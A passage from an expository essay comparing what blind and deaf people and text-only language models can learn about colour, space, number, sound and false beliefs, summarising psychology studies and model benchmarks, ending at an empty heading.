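Blind adults may know these words as well as anyone, but blind toddlers are slower to start saying them. Campbell and colleagues used a checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. They matched each of 36 blind children with two sighted children who had the same vocabulary size, and compared the groups on ten highly visual words, ten words about sound and ten abstract words such as "time" and "pretend". They found that sighted children were 7.08 times likelier to say the visual words, but the groups didn't differ reliably on the abstract words or the words about sound.

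This figure is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds. If a sighted child has an 80% chance of saying a word, the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing those odds by 7.08 gives 0.56 to 1, which is a 36% chance for a blind child, so the sighted child is only about twice as likely to say the word. In the published model, 7.08 measures how much wider the gap between blind and sighted children was for visual words than for words about sound.

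Seven of the ten visual words were colours, and the others were "look", "see" and "dark". The result may therefore apply more to colour words than to words like "see". That would help reconcile it with Landau and Gleitman's observation that blind children say "look" and "see" about as early and as often as sighted children. Parents may also have under-reported colour words if they assumed that a blind child couldn't be using them. But some blind children were saying colour words at 16 months, so children can say them even that early without having seen colour. Campbell and colleagues suggest that blind children may put off words that are of little use to them, which would be a sensible delay rather than a failure to learn.

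In the same study, the researchers tested whether late language exposure holds back deaf children's learning of abstract words in particular. No child can see or hear "tomorrow", so children presumably depend heavily on language to learn what it means. The researchers compared 20 deaf children who were learning spoken English with cochlear implants against 40 hearing children. They also compared 36 deaf children who had started to learn ASL late against 72 who had learned it from birth. They again matched the children on total vocabulary.

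The children with implants were less likely than hearing children to say the words on the list, and the gap in odds was 2.43 times wider for abstract words than for visual ones. Part of the overall gap probably reflects their delay in learning words, because the analysis adjusted for age and they were about a year older than hearing children with equally large vocabularies. The extra gap for abstract words is harder to explain by delay, and it is what one would expect if those words depend most on language.

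The late signers showed no such pattern. They were about as likely as early signers to say the words, and they weren't especially behind on abstract ones. Campbell and colleagues then pooled the groups to compare 112 children who had language from birth with 56 who got it late. The early group's odds of saying a given word were 6.42 times the late group's, but the gap was no wider for abstract words than for visual ones.

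The two comparisons may conflict because the implants transmit speech imperfectly as well as late. The children may also have been too young for the test. If children exposed to language late say hardly any abstract words at this age, a special delay with those words could not appear until they are older.

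## Space and number

Blind people can learn about space through their own senses, unlike colour. A blind child can feel the edge of a table, hear a voice across the room and walk from one to the other. So when blind people know how a room is laid out, or that elephants are bigger than cows, they may not have learned it from language.

Studies of deaf people with little or no language test the reverse, whether perception alone is enough.

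### New routes through a room

*Spatial knowledge in a young blind child* (Landau, Spelke and Gleitman, 1984) also describes Kelli, the blind girl who "looked" with her hands. She was born about three months early and lost her sight soon afterwards. At 31 months, she visited a small playroom for the first time. The researchers led her from her mother's chair to some pillows and back, twice, then did the same with a table and a basket of toys, naming each place when she reached it. They then asked her to take routes she had never walked, such as from the table to the basket.

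To do this, she had to combine two routes she knew into one she didn't. Suppose the table is three steps east of her mother and the basket is four steps north of her mother. If each position is written as (steps east, steps north), then:

table to basket = (0, 4) − (3, 0) = (−3, 4)

From the table, the basket is three steps west and four steps north, or five steps away in a straight line. Kelli needed some representation of the room from which she could infer the new direction, though she didn't need to do arithmetic.

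She turned towards the right object on 11 of 12 trials. On eight trials she finished within the 40-degree slice of the room that contained the object. By chance, she would have done so on only one or two. She didn't go back through her mother's position on the successful trials. Five sighted children aged about three, wearing opaque goggles, finished in the right slice on an average of 7.4 of 12 trials, and six blindfolded students did so on an average of 10.8.

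Kelli was worse at judging distance. In another experiment, she had to carry a rattle or a pillow to places where no object stood, so she couldn't just walk until she bumped into something. She chose directions about as well as before, but her distances were off by 27% on average.

Several further tests ruled out simpler explanations. The researchers rotated the whole arrangement by 90 degrees while Kelli was out of the room. Afterwards she went to an object's old position on only one of eight trials, so she wasn't following a smell or a hum from somewhere in the room. She also succeeded on all eight trials with an experimenter who didn't know which place was correct. Finally, the researchers put her in a room with one object without giving her a tour first. She finished in the right direction on only two of 12 trials, asked for help on every trial and walked past the object four times, so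 she wasn't finding objects by their echoes.

Kelli first used a map at four and a half. It was a piece of cardboard with two wooden blocks glued to it, one representing her and the other the toy basket. "It's the pretend room?" she asked. In the formal test that followed, she finished in the right direction on 10 of 13 trials.

Kelli is only one child, and other studies of blind people's spatial abilities conflict. In some, people who lost their sight early did worse than those who lost it later. Landau and colleagues suggest that sight may help people use spatial knowledge even though they can acquire it without sight. Their results still refute the stronger idea that a blind child can't gain adequate knowledge of space. But language played a small part in Kelli's success. She used it to learn the places' names and understand where she was asked to go, but she learned the directions and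 distances by walking.

### From touch to sight

In 1688 the Irish natural philosopher William Molyneux wrote to Locke to ask whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by sight the objects they knew by touch. Locke thought they could not.

Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See, Do They Know What They're Looking At?* describes an experiment in which Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues investigated the question with five young people in India in 2011. The patients, aged 8 to 17, had been blind from birth, with treatable cataracts or clouded corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark but couldn't make out shapes. The researchers tested them within two days of the operation on the first eye.

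On each trial, the patients felt or saw a simple toy shape and then chose the same shape from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt both the first shape and the pair, and 92% of the time when they saw both. When they felt the first shape and chose by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Three of the patients took the test again between five days and a few months later and got about 80% right, without having received any training.

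The researchers concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no. But the patients may have had trouble because they did not yet see the shapes as solid objects, rather than because they couldn't connect sight to touch. They could have earned their high scores on the sight-only test by matching corners and edges between views.

The rapid improvement matters as much as the initial failure. One of the patients began matching what he saw with what he had felt within five days of ordinary life. Two sources of knowledge about shape can therefore be separate at first and still be organised similarly enough for a person to connect them quickly.

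### Seeing a place without words for it

*Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition* (Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of deaf children in Istanbul who had no access to speech or to Turkish Sign Language and communicated with their families by homesign. The researchers first showed short videos to five of these children and ten hearing children and asked them to describe what happened. In one, a toolbox moves onto the top of a school bus.

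Both groups often described the movement. The homesigning children might point to the box, trace its path and point to the bus. But only 3% of their gestured sentences showed where one object ended up in relation to the other, compared with 28% of the hearing children's spoken sentences. This is surprising, because holding one hand above the other seems an easy way to show that a box is on a bus.

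The researchers then tested 13 homesigning children and 13 hearing children on a task that didn't require them to describe anything. Each child saw two identical three-shelf boxes with a card on each shelf. The experimenter showed which card in the first box was the "winner", and the child had to find the winner on the same shelf of the second box. In a harder version, the cards had patterns, and the card whose pattern matched the winner's was always on the wrong shelf. After each trial, the child had to point to the winner's place in the first box.

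| Task | Homesigning children | Hearing children |
|---|---|---|
| Find the same shelf, plain cards | 45% | 74% |
| Find the same shelf, misleading patterns | 42% | 54% |
| Remember the original shelf | 64% | 87% |

Even when the homesigning children remembered the original shelf, they found its match in the second box only 46% of the time, compared with 67% for the hearing children. Guessing would give 33%. The homesigning children did well on easy check trials, so they seem to have understood the game. Gentner and colleagues think that words such as "top" and "middle" help children divide up a space and remember its parts. In earlier experiments, hearing preschoolers found the right shelf more often if the experimenter used such words, and they still did better a few days later, when nobody used the words.

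The researchers matched the groups on a test of mentally fitting shapes together, but the match was imperfect. The homesigning children were eight months older on average, and the 13 hearing children were the closest matches from a group of 23. If hearing children generally scored higher on the shapes test, some of those selected may have done worse than usual that day and would probably outscore the homesigners on any other test. The homesigners had also missed most of what other children learn by being told, not just words for places.

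Karadöller, Sümer and colleagues (2022), in *Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language*, point out another problem, which is that the groups differed in both deafness and access to language. They therefore compared deaf people with other deaf people. They tested 23 children of about eight who had started to learn Turkish Sign Language at school two years earlier, and 21 who had signed from birth. They also tested 23 adults who had learned to sign late and 26 who had signed from birth.

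Participants described pictures of objects placed side by side, such as a pencil to the left of a sheet of paper. They then took a surprise recognition test on these pictures. Among both children and adults, the late signers remembered the pictures about as well as those who had signed from birth. How participants had described a picture made no reliable difference to whether they remembered it.

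This could mean that two years of sign language is enough to fix the problem found in homesigners, or that the problem had little to do with spatial words. The memory test may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, since people remember pictures well, describing them helps further, and there was no time limit. Karadöller and colleagues recommend following the same deaf children from before they are first exposed to a language until afterwards, which nobody has done yet.

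### The red wall

A sign language that emerged in Nicaragua in the 1970s allowed a different comparison. Deaf children from across the country met at new special schools and built a shared language from the gestures they had used at home. National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* reports that the first children never settled on a consistent way to sign left and right, while those who joined in the 1980s developed clearer conventions.

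In 2010 the psychologist Jennie Pyers and her colleagues gave adults from both groups two tasks, which Medical Xpress' *Researchers Find Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010) describes. In the first, each person stood in a small rectangular room with three black walls and one red wall and watched a researcher hide an object in a corner. The researchers then blindfolded the person and turned them slowly until they lost their bearings. In the second, the room was a tabletop model, and the researchers rotated the model instead of the person.

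The shape of the room narrows the search to two corners. If the object is in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the diagonally opposite corner fits that description too. Only the red wall distinguishes them, and "left of the red wall" is a convenient way to remember which corner is correct.

The younger signers did better than the older signers on both tasks, and about as well as American college students. The older signers still did better than young children, and they made different mistakes. Children tend to use the room's shape and ignore the red wall, so they often choose the opposite corner. The older signers found the task slow and difficult, and their mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong corners.

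The detailed results also suggest that language played a role. Gentner and colleagues report that signers who were more consistent in marking left and right did better after being turned around. Success with the rotated model was instead associated with how signers marked the object used as a reference point.

The two groups lived in the same city and shared a culture, and the older signers had more experience of both signing and finding their way around. But they were also older when tested, and they had attended the schools when these were new, so their education may have differed. The groups also differed in how well they understood other people's false beliefs, which could reflect a broader effect of the richer language. Even if language caused the difference, the younger signers may simply have repeated a phrase such as "left of red" to themselves while they searched. In that case, language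 would have helped them with the task, but the result wouldn't show that people need language to represent space.

Gentner and colleagues describe a deaf boy who had no schooling or conventional language in childhood and moved to the United States at 13. He could show with gestures how many objects were in a picture but not that a cat was on top of a dog, and he couldn't find his way after being disoriented. This fits the results from Nicaragua, although so little is known about his early life that the cause of his difficulties is uncertain.

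### More than three

The boy could show how many objects he saw, but other deaf people without a conventional language have had trouble with larger numbers. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language. They were in their twenties, had jobs and handled money. Most could reliably judge whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more or less than a 100-unit note.

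Earlier evidence about how people think about number without number words came mainly from the Pirahã and the Mundurukú, two peoples in the Brazilian Amazon whose languages lack words for large exact numbers. Both have trouble matching large sets exactly, but their cultures also give them few reasons to do so. The Nicaraguan homesigners, in contrast, lived among people who counted routinely.

The researchers showed the homesigners cards with different numbers of objects and asked how many there were. They answered by holding up fingers. They were always right for one, two and three objects. For larger sets, their accuracy was 44% with unlimited time and 31% when they saw the card for only a second or two. Their wrong answers were usually close. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school did about as badly with a brief look, at 34%, but given unlimited time they counted and did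 far better than the homesigners.

The same difference appeared when nobody had to communicate a number. In one task, the researcher laid out some discs and the participant had to lay out the same number. In another, the researcher knocked on the participant's fist and the participant had to knock back as many times. Across six such tasks, the results were as follows:

| Group | One to three items | More than three items |
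|---|---|---|
| Four homesigners | 93% | 33% |
| Four unschooled hearing adults | 100% | 91% |
| Two deaf adults fluent in ASL | 100% | 94% |

The unschooled group makes lack of schooling an unlikely explanation, and the ASL signers make deafness and signing unlikely ones. But the groups are very small, and the two ASL signers were in their sixties and lived in a different culture.

The homesigners did understand that sets have exact sizes. The researcher put some objects in a box and held up fingers to show how many. If she only stirred the objects, the homesigners nearly always repeated her gesture. If she removed one object or doubled the number, they always changed the gesture, usually in the right direction. They knew the number had changed but had no reliable way to work out the new one.

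They probably lacked a counting routine, a fixed list of words or signs in which each stands for one more than the last. They sometimes matched fingers to objects one by one, which brought them close to the answer when they could see the objects. But they didn't do this when counting knocks, where it would have helped most. Spaepen and colleagues note that tally marks, written numerals or an abacus might also lead people to exact numbers, so the missing element may be a stable set of symbols rather than language as a whole.

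### Turning the compass

A text-only model is in the opposite position to a homesigner. It has learned from text containing many number words and spatial words, but it has never seen a set of objects or walked across a room. As with the patients who gained sight, one can ask how much experience it would need to connect what it has learned with a new kind of input.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 small grids typed as rows of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a direction word such as "left". After some examples, the model had to label new grids, some of which needed a word, such as "right", that the examples hadn't included. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 learned the words in the examples and extended the pattern to several new ones.

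GPT-3 could have seen similar grids during training, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. After a quarter-turn clockwise, a 1 at the right-hand edge counts as "north" and a 1 at the bottom counts as "east". Ordinary text doesn't use the words this way, but the relations between them stay the same. In other worlds, the researchers scrambled the labels, which destroyed these relations. The largest model did much better in the rotated worlds than in the scrambled ones, as we would expect if it used the relations between the words. The researchers also ran these tests with colour words and numerical colour codes.

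This helps with the problem of the turned colour wheel, where the arrangement of the words doesn't settle which colour each one names. A few labelled examples can settle it for all the words. But a typed grid is still text, so the experiment shows only that a model can connect words to positions on a page of symbols, which is easier than connecting them to a real room.

### Cities and new layouts

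Models can also encode where real places are. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the text-only Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and fitted a simple formula to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal numbers. With the largest model, the formula explained about 90% of the variation in position among places around the world that it hadn't been fitted to. It did much worse for locations within New York City.

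Writers mention neighbouring cities together, say which country they are in and sometimes give their coordinates, so a model can learn a map of the world from text without working out a route. By contrast, nobody had written about the playroom, and Kelli had to work out its layout from a few short walks.

Drawing requires a model to combine familiar parts in new ways. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Pratyusha Sharma, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked language models to write programs that draw shapes, objects and scenes. The models could arrange the parts of quite complex scenes sensibly, and their drawings improved when the researchers repeatedly asked for a better version. They had more trouble with textures and precise shapes, and were worse at recognising a drawing from its code than at producing one.

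The ARC-AGI puzzles come closer to testing whether a model can handle an unfamiliar layout. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, such as blocks falling to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A language model receives the grids as rows of digits. In January 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that the text-only model DeepSeek-R1 solved about 16% of a set of unpublished puzzles. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained further in step-by-step reasoning to make R1, solved about 7%.

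By early 2026, the leading models were solving more than 90% of the puzzles in this original version of the test. Their scores show that a model can work with a new layout when given only a description made of symbols. Most of these models had also trained on images, however, so they may not have learned the skill from text alone.

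## Sound, for deaf people and for text models

Knowing about sound without hearing can mean several things. A person may know facts about sounds, such as that thunder is loud. They may know how sounds compare, such as which of two notes is higher, or whether an oboe sounds more like a clarinet than like a piano. They may also know how words sound, such as that "toe" rhymes with "go" but not with "shoe". Anyone can learn from a book that thunder is loud, but it is less obvious how they could learn from one what an oboe sounds like.

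### Feeling a sound

Unlike colour, sound can also reach people through touch, because it makes things vibrate. Karen Emmorey and her colleagues played sounds as vibrations to deaf people who had signed ASL from birth, and asked them to describe the sounds in ASL. According to Campbell and colleagues, the signers described 95% of the sounds and answered "I don't know" for the other 5%. Some descriptions used established signs for properties of sound, such as "loud". Others named the source, or depicted the sound with the shape and movement of their hands.

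The 95% is the share of sounds the signers described, and they may have described fewer correctly. They were also feeling the vibrations as they answered, so the result doesn't show how much they had learned from language and how much by touch.

Touch conveys only part of a sound. Nautilus explains that people hear vibrations between 20 and 20,000 hertz (cycles per second), and that the same vibrations can reach the skin through the air or solid objects. Some deaf concertgoers hold balloons to feel them better. But skin responds mainly to vibrations below about 1,000 hertz, so a deaf listener can feel a drumbeat much more easily than the brightness of a violin.

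Other evidence about deaf adults is hard to interpret. In *Exploring conceptual representation and grounding through perceptual strength norms in deaf individuals*, Amenta and colleagues (2024) asked early-deaf Italians how strongly they could experience the meanings of 200 words through each sense. The deaf participants gave lower ratings for hearing than hearing people do, and higher ratings for some other senses. Speed and colleagues found no gap between blind and sighted people's ratings for vision, and suggest that sound may be harder than sight to learn about indirectly. They also point out that they had asked how "people" experience things, while Amenta and colleagues asked how "you" do. A deaf person who knows that thunder is loud could truthfully answer the second question with a low rating for hearing.

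Language may also help less with sound than with colour. In *The differential coding of perception in the world's languages* (2018), Majid, Roberts and colleagues asked 313 speakers and signers of 20 languages to describe colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. On average across the languages, people agreed more about what to call a colour than about how to describe a sound, although English speakers described sounds fairly consistently.

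Three of those languages were sign languages, but the researchers left out the sounds when they tested deaf signers. The omission is understandable, but there is little research on what deaf people know about sound. Several studies have asked blind adults which colours are alike or what colours suggest, but there seems to be no equivalent study asking deaf adults which pitches or instruments are alike.

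### What deaf readers know about rhyme

Researchers know more about deaf people's knowledge of how words sound, because it may matter for learning to read. *Orthographic and Phonological Code Activation in Deaf and Hearing Readers* compared deaf and hearing people who understood written passages about equally well. In one test, participants saw three pictures and picked the one whose name had a different first sound or a different vowel. In the other, they joined the first sound of one picture's name to the end of another's. For example, pictures of a bird and a toe make "bow". Joining the spellings would give "boe", so the task requires some knowledge of what rhymes with "toe".

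The deaf readers scored 65% and 63% on the two tests, and the hearing readers scored 88% and 87%. Guessing would give 33% on the picture-choice test, so the deaf readers knew a good deal about how words sound. They could have learned it from spelling, lip-reading, speech lessons or some remaining hearing, so the scores don't show how much reading alone can teach.

Deaf readers may also know how a word sounds without using that knowledge. *Reading with deaf eyes* tested deaf adults on made-up spellings that sound like real words, such as "brane" for "brain", and had them choose the best-matching picture. It concludes that deaf readers' use of word sounds depends on the task. Similarly, many blind people could name the colours of fruit but didn't sort fruit by colour.

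### Six kinds of sensation, described in writing

A text-only model can't feel vibrations or read lips, so everything it encodes about sound comes from text. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, measured how much three OpenAI models had learned this way. Four of the six modalities involved sound, and the other two were colour and taste.

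The researchers told each model what kind of thing it would compare and gave it a similarity scale from 0 to 1. They showed it three pairs with the ratings people had given, then a new pair to rate. They collected ten ratings for every pair, averaged them and correlated the averages with human data. For some domains the human data were direct similarity ratings, and for others they were measures of how often people mistook one item for another. The table gives the best result in each domain.

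| Domain | Items compared | Correlation with people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 notes across two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds, such as "b" and "sh" | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments, such as oboe and piano | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

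Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as trained on text, but GPT-4 was also trained on images. GPT-4's advantage over the average of the older models still probably came from better training on text. Images should help most with colour, but the advantage was about the same for colour (0.15) as for pitch (0.16). The older models also did well without images. The judgments of all three models correlated above 0.6 with people's on pitch, loudness and colour.

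The lower scores partly reflect disagreement among people. The researchers estimated how well one group of people would predict another's average ratings, and got 0.95 for pitch but only 0.63 for consonants. GPT-4's 0.57 for consonants was therefore close to the best score that could be expected. They had no such estimate for timbre, but the timbre data combine 1,217 people's judgments, so disagreement is less likely to explain the low correlation.

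### Does notation make the difference?

Timbre is the quality that makes an oboe and a trumpet sound different when they play the same note. Pitch may be easier to learn from text than timbre because people can write it down precisely. A writer can state that one note is 262 hertz and another 523, but there is no comparable unit for the sound of an oboe. Siedenburg and Saitis (2023) observe in *The language of sounds unheard* that most Western languages have few adjectives specific to sound, so people borrow words such as "bright", "dark" and "rough" from other senses.

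The table fits this explanation. Marjieh and colleagues described pitches in hertz, loudness in decibels and colours by numerical codes, and these three domains have the highest scores. They described instruments only by name. However, numbers can also make the task too easy, because a model that knows nothing about loudness could still work out that 71.1 is closer to 71.6 than to 74.6.

Pitch requires more than subtraction. The distance between two notes in semitones, the smallest steps on a piano, depends on the ratio of their frequencies:

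semitones = 12 × log₂(f₂ / f₁)

Notes at 262 and 523 hertz are 12 semitones, or an octave, apart because the second has double the frequency of the first. Western listeners tend to hear notes an octave apart as especially alike, so they would judge 262 hertz to be more like 523 than like 494, although 494 is the closer number. The models' ratings showed the same jump in similarity at exactly 12 semitones.

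When the researchers shifted the frequencies slightly so that they no longer matched any standard note, the correlations stayed between 0.86 (GPT-3) and 0.95 (GPT-4), so the models weren't just looking up frequencies in a table of notes. But textbooks state that doubling a frequency raises a note by an octave, and a model that had learned this rule could apply it to any pair of numbers. Applying the rule still counts as knowing how pitches relate, though it is closer to knowing music theory than to knowing what an octave sounds like.

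The colour results suggest that notation helps but isn't essential. GPT-4's correlation with people fell only from 0.84 to 0.79 when colour names replaced the codes. This didn't fully remove the notation, because the names, which included "guppie green" and "vivid gamboge", come from a website that lists them beside their codes. With only words that people associated with each colour, the correlation was 0.53, close to the scores for taste and consonants.

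Some of the human data could also have been in GPT-4's training data. Siedenburg and Saitis note that the loudness data were published in 1978 and the timbre data in 2018, before the models were trained. The pitch and consonant data were new. The models scored highest on pitch and lowest on timbre, so memorised data can't explain why they did better on pitch.

### Pitch without numbers

Asking about pitch without giving any frequencies is a fairer test of the notation explanation. In *AudioBERT* (2024), Ok, Yoo and Lee introduced AuditoryBench, a set of questions about animal sounds and pitch, and concluded that language models severely lacked knowledge of sound. According to *Imagine to Hear* (2025), the set has 6,212 sentences about animal sounds and 15,502 about pitch.

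*AuditoryBench++* (Ok et al., 2025) checked and extended these questions. In its pitch task, a model reads the names of two sound sources, mostly musical instruments, and picks the one that sounds higher. The table compares two text-only models with a program that always gives the most common answer.

| Task | Most common answer | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (30 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
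| Which is higher? | 52% | 52% | 57% |
| Which lasts longer? | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Which is louder? | 57% | 46% | 50% |
| Which animal makes this sound? | 27% | 56% | 72% |
| What follows from a described sound? | 25% | 69% | 72% |

These results support the notation explanation. The models did little better than chance at comparing pitches when they had only the names of the sources. They did much better on animal sounds, for which writers have a crude notation in spelled-out words such as "meow".

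The comparison has weaknesses, though. The models are smaller than GPT-4, and answering the questions is a different task from rating similarity. Some questions may have no clear answer, since the same instrument can play both high and low notes. The right answers about loudness came from recordings, where a bird near the microphone can be louder than a distant truck. Ok and colleagues also report no scores for people.

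A lack of training on sound may not be the main problem either. A version of Qwen3 that had also trained on sound scored only 62% on written questions about pitch. Training on recordings therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it learned from them to answer a written question.

### The sound of an oboe

Siedenburg and Saitis tested timbre more closely. In an earlier experiment, 540 people listened to low, middle and high notes on eight orchestral instruments and rated each note on 20 scales, such as "deep, thick, heavy" and "woody". The researchers asked ChatGPT for the same ratings in about 50 separate conversations, giving it only the instrument's name and whether the note was low, middle or high. The human ratings were published after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them.

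ChatGPT's ratings agreed with people's on 12 of the 20 scales. The correlation was 0.86 for "deep, thick, heavy" and 0.81 for "sparkling, brilliant, bright". Both scales are related to pitch, which the prompt had already specified, so a model could call a low note deep without knowing much about timbre.

The pattern of which scales go together in ChatGPT's ratings was unrelated to the pattern in listeners' ratings (the correlation was −0.07). On the "brassy, metallic" scale, ChatGPT's ratings were very consistent across conversations, but listeners hardly agreed with one another. ChatGPT may have judged which instruments belong to the brass family, while listeners judged the notes they heard.

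Text still contains some information about how things sound. In *What Do Language Models Hear?*, Ngo and Kim (2024) took a language model's internal numbers for phrases such as "the sound of fireworks" and an audio program's numbers for recordings of the same things. They fitted a simple formula that brought the matching pairs together for 70 kinds of sound. They then tested it on recordings of 30 other kinds, checking whether the right name was among the three closest of 144 candidates, which would happen 2% of the time by chance.

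The best result was 25%, for GPT-2 XL, a text-only model from 2019. It dropped to chance when the researchers shuffled the names. The method worked best for speech and musical instruments. It could place an unfamiliar sound because the sound's neighbours were often the same in both sets of numbers. Fireworks, for example, were close to thunder and gunshots in each.

The 25% came with an audio program trained on people's labels to sort sounds into categories. With one trained on unlabelled recordings, GPT-2 XL scored only 10%. So much of the match may come from categories such as "instrument" that people use both in writing and in labelling sounds, but some of it remains without the labels.

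### Rhyme and music theory

The most recent broad test shows that notation alone isn't enough. For *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from everyday noises to recording technology. The 12 open-weight models scored from 46% (Llama 2) to 86% (Phi-4), where guessing would give 25%. Five leading commercial models scored 92% to 96%, but three had helped to write the questions, and some had trained on sound.

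On average, the open-weight models did worst on rhyme and on syllables and stress (both 49%), followed by music theory (53%). The notation explanation doesn't easily account for the music theory score, since music theory has one of the most developed notations of any subject. The questions may take several steps to work out, while Marjieh and colleagues' models could do well by comparing two numbers. Notation seems to help most when the question already uses it and requires little calculation.

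Dictionaries have a notation for pronunciation, but ordinary writing doesn't use it, so the spellings of "flour" and "flower" don't show that the words sound the same. Lu and colleagues attribute the models' trouble with rhyme to a lack of exposure to speech. Another likely cause is that models receive text in tokens, so even the shared letters of "cat" and "hat" may not be directly available to them. Deaf readers can see the letters, and many have also been taught to pronounce them.

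Lu and colleagues then connected eight of the models to an audio program, training only the connection and leaving the language models unchanged. The models that had answered more questions about sound correctly from text also tended to understand recordings better, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 across the tests. Knowledge learned from text may therefore be useful once a model receives sound, but there were only eight models, and the better ones may have been better at everything.

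## What other people believe

People can't see or hear beliefs, so they work out what others think from what those others do, say and have had the chance to notice. Deaf people without a conventional language can still watch others, so studies of them show how much someone can learn about beliefs by watching. A text-only model has never watched anyone, but its training text describes many characters who know, suspect and misunderstand things.

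### Where will Sally look?

The false-belief task is the standard test of what someone understands about beliefs. In the best-known version, an experimenter uses two dolls, Sally and Anne, to act out a story for a child. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. A child who gets these right but says that Sally will look in the box has followed the story without taking her belief into account.

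The test works only if Sally's belief is false. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (Begby, 2023) traces this idea to a debate about chimpanzees. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff reported that chimpanzees could predict how a person would solve a problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others objected that a chimpanzee could do this just by working out its own solution. When Sally is mistaken, the child's own knowledge gives the wrong answer, so the child has to distinguish Sally's belief from their own.

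In the first study to give children a false-belief task, published in 1983, none of the three-year-olds passed reliably, but 57% of those aged four to six did, and 86% of those aged six to nine. With dolls instead of a spoken story, 85% of children aged about four and a half passed. The task tests only part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to reason about mental states, because it doesn't test understanding of emotions or intentions. It also requires attention, memory and enough language to follow the story, and the language requirement is a problem when the child is deaf.

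### Deaf children of hearing parents

In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave two versions of the Sally task to 26 severely or profoundly deaf Australian children, whose average age was about ten and a half. Meristo and Surian (2025) describe the study in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*. The story was told with toys and through an interpreter who combined signs with speech. The children's non-verbal intelligence was normal, but only 35% passed both versions. Two of the 26 had deaf parents who signed, and both did well.

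Peterson and Siegal followed this up with a larger study that used three false-belief tasks:

| Group | Children | Average age | Tasks passed, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, learned to sign late | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Deaf, with a deaf signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf, spoke and didn't sign at home | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

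The late signers did reliably worse than every other group in the table, including hearing children half their age. The children who spoke had milder hearing loss, so they had probably followed much more of the conversation around them.

Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. The children used either ASL or spoken English, and had either deaf or hearing parents. Those with hearing parents were significantly delayed in understanding what other people believe, whichever language they used. Meristo and Surian count the study among those confirming that deaf children do well if they have skilled signers at home from birth. So neither deafness itself nor signing can be the cause of the delay.

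Researchers have also found the delay on tasks that use little or no language, which makes it less likely that the late learners understood beliefs and simply failed to follow the questions. Meristo and other colleagues showed silent scenes to ten deaf and ten hearing toddlers of about 23 months and tracked where they looked in anticipation of what a character would do. The groups did equally well when the character's belief was true, but the hearing toddlers did better when it was false.

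Researchers disagree about what such looking tasks measure. *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* argues that children already have concepts such as belief, and that social experience helps them use these concepts. On that view, the deaf toddlers had the concept of belief but less practice in applying it. Whichever view is right, the wording of a question is unlikely to explain their result, because the task didn't include one.

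Deaf children with hearing parents don't always have these delays. In another study that Meristo and Surian review, 25 children who had received cochlear implants at around 12 months did as well as 25 hearing children. Doctors now diagnose deafness earlier than they did in the 1990s, so the 35% pass rate is probably a poor guide to how deaf children do today.

### Catching up

Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, looked at what happens once late learners become fluent. They tested 33 children aged 4 to 12, all of whom understood ASL as well as expected for their age. Twelve were deaf children who had first encountered ASL between the ages of three months and seven years, and finding them took four years. The other 21 had signed from birth.

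The late signers seem to have caught up on false-belief questions asked in ASL, getting 80% right compared with 82% for the others. They still did worse on the full set of questions about mental states (75% against 83%), and moral judgments accounted for much of that gap. Children who had waited longer for ASL tended to score lower on the full set.

The researchers also scanned children's brains while a narrator signed stories. They focused on the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear that responds strongly when people think about beliefs and desires. In young children, this area also responds to other information about people, such as what they look like and how they are related. The response to this other information fades as children grow older, so the area becomes more selective.

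In the late signers, the area was less selective than in children of the same age who had signed from birth. Its response was similar to that of younger children, who have had language for about as long as the late signers. The late signers understood the test questions, so late exposure to language seems to affect more than a child's ability to understand them. But the group had only twelve children, and a comparison across the whole brain found no reliable difference. It is also unclear how a less selective response would disadvantage a child who answers false-belief questions as well as other children do.

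### Cookies and a matchbox

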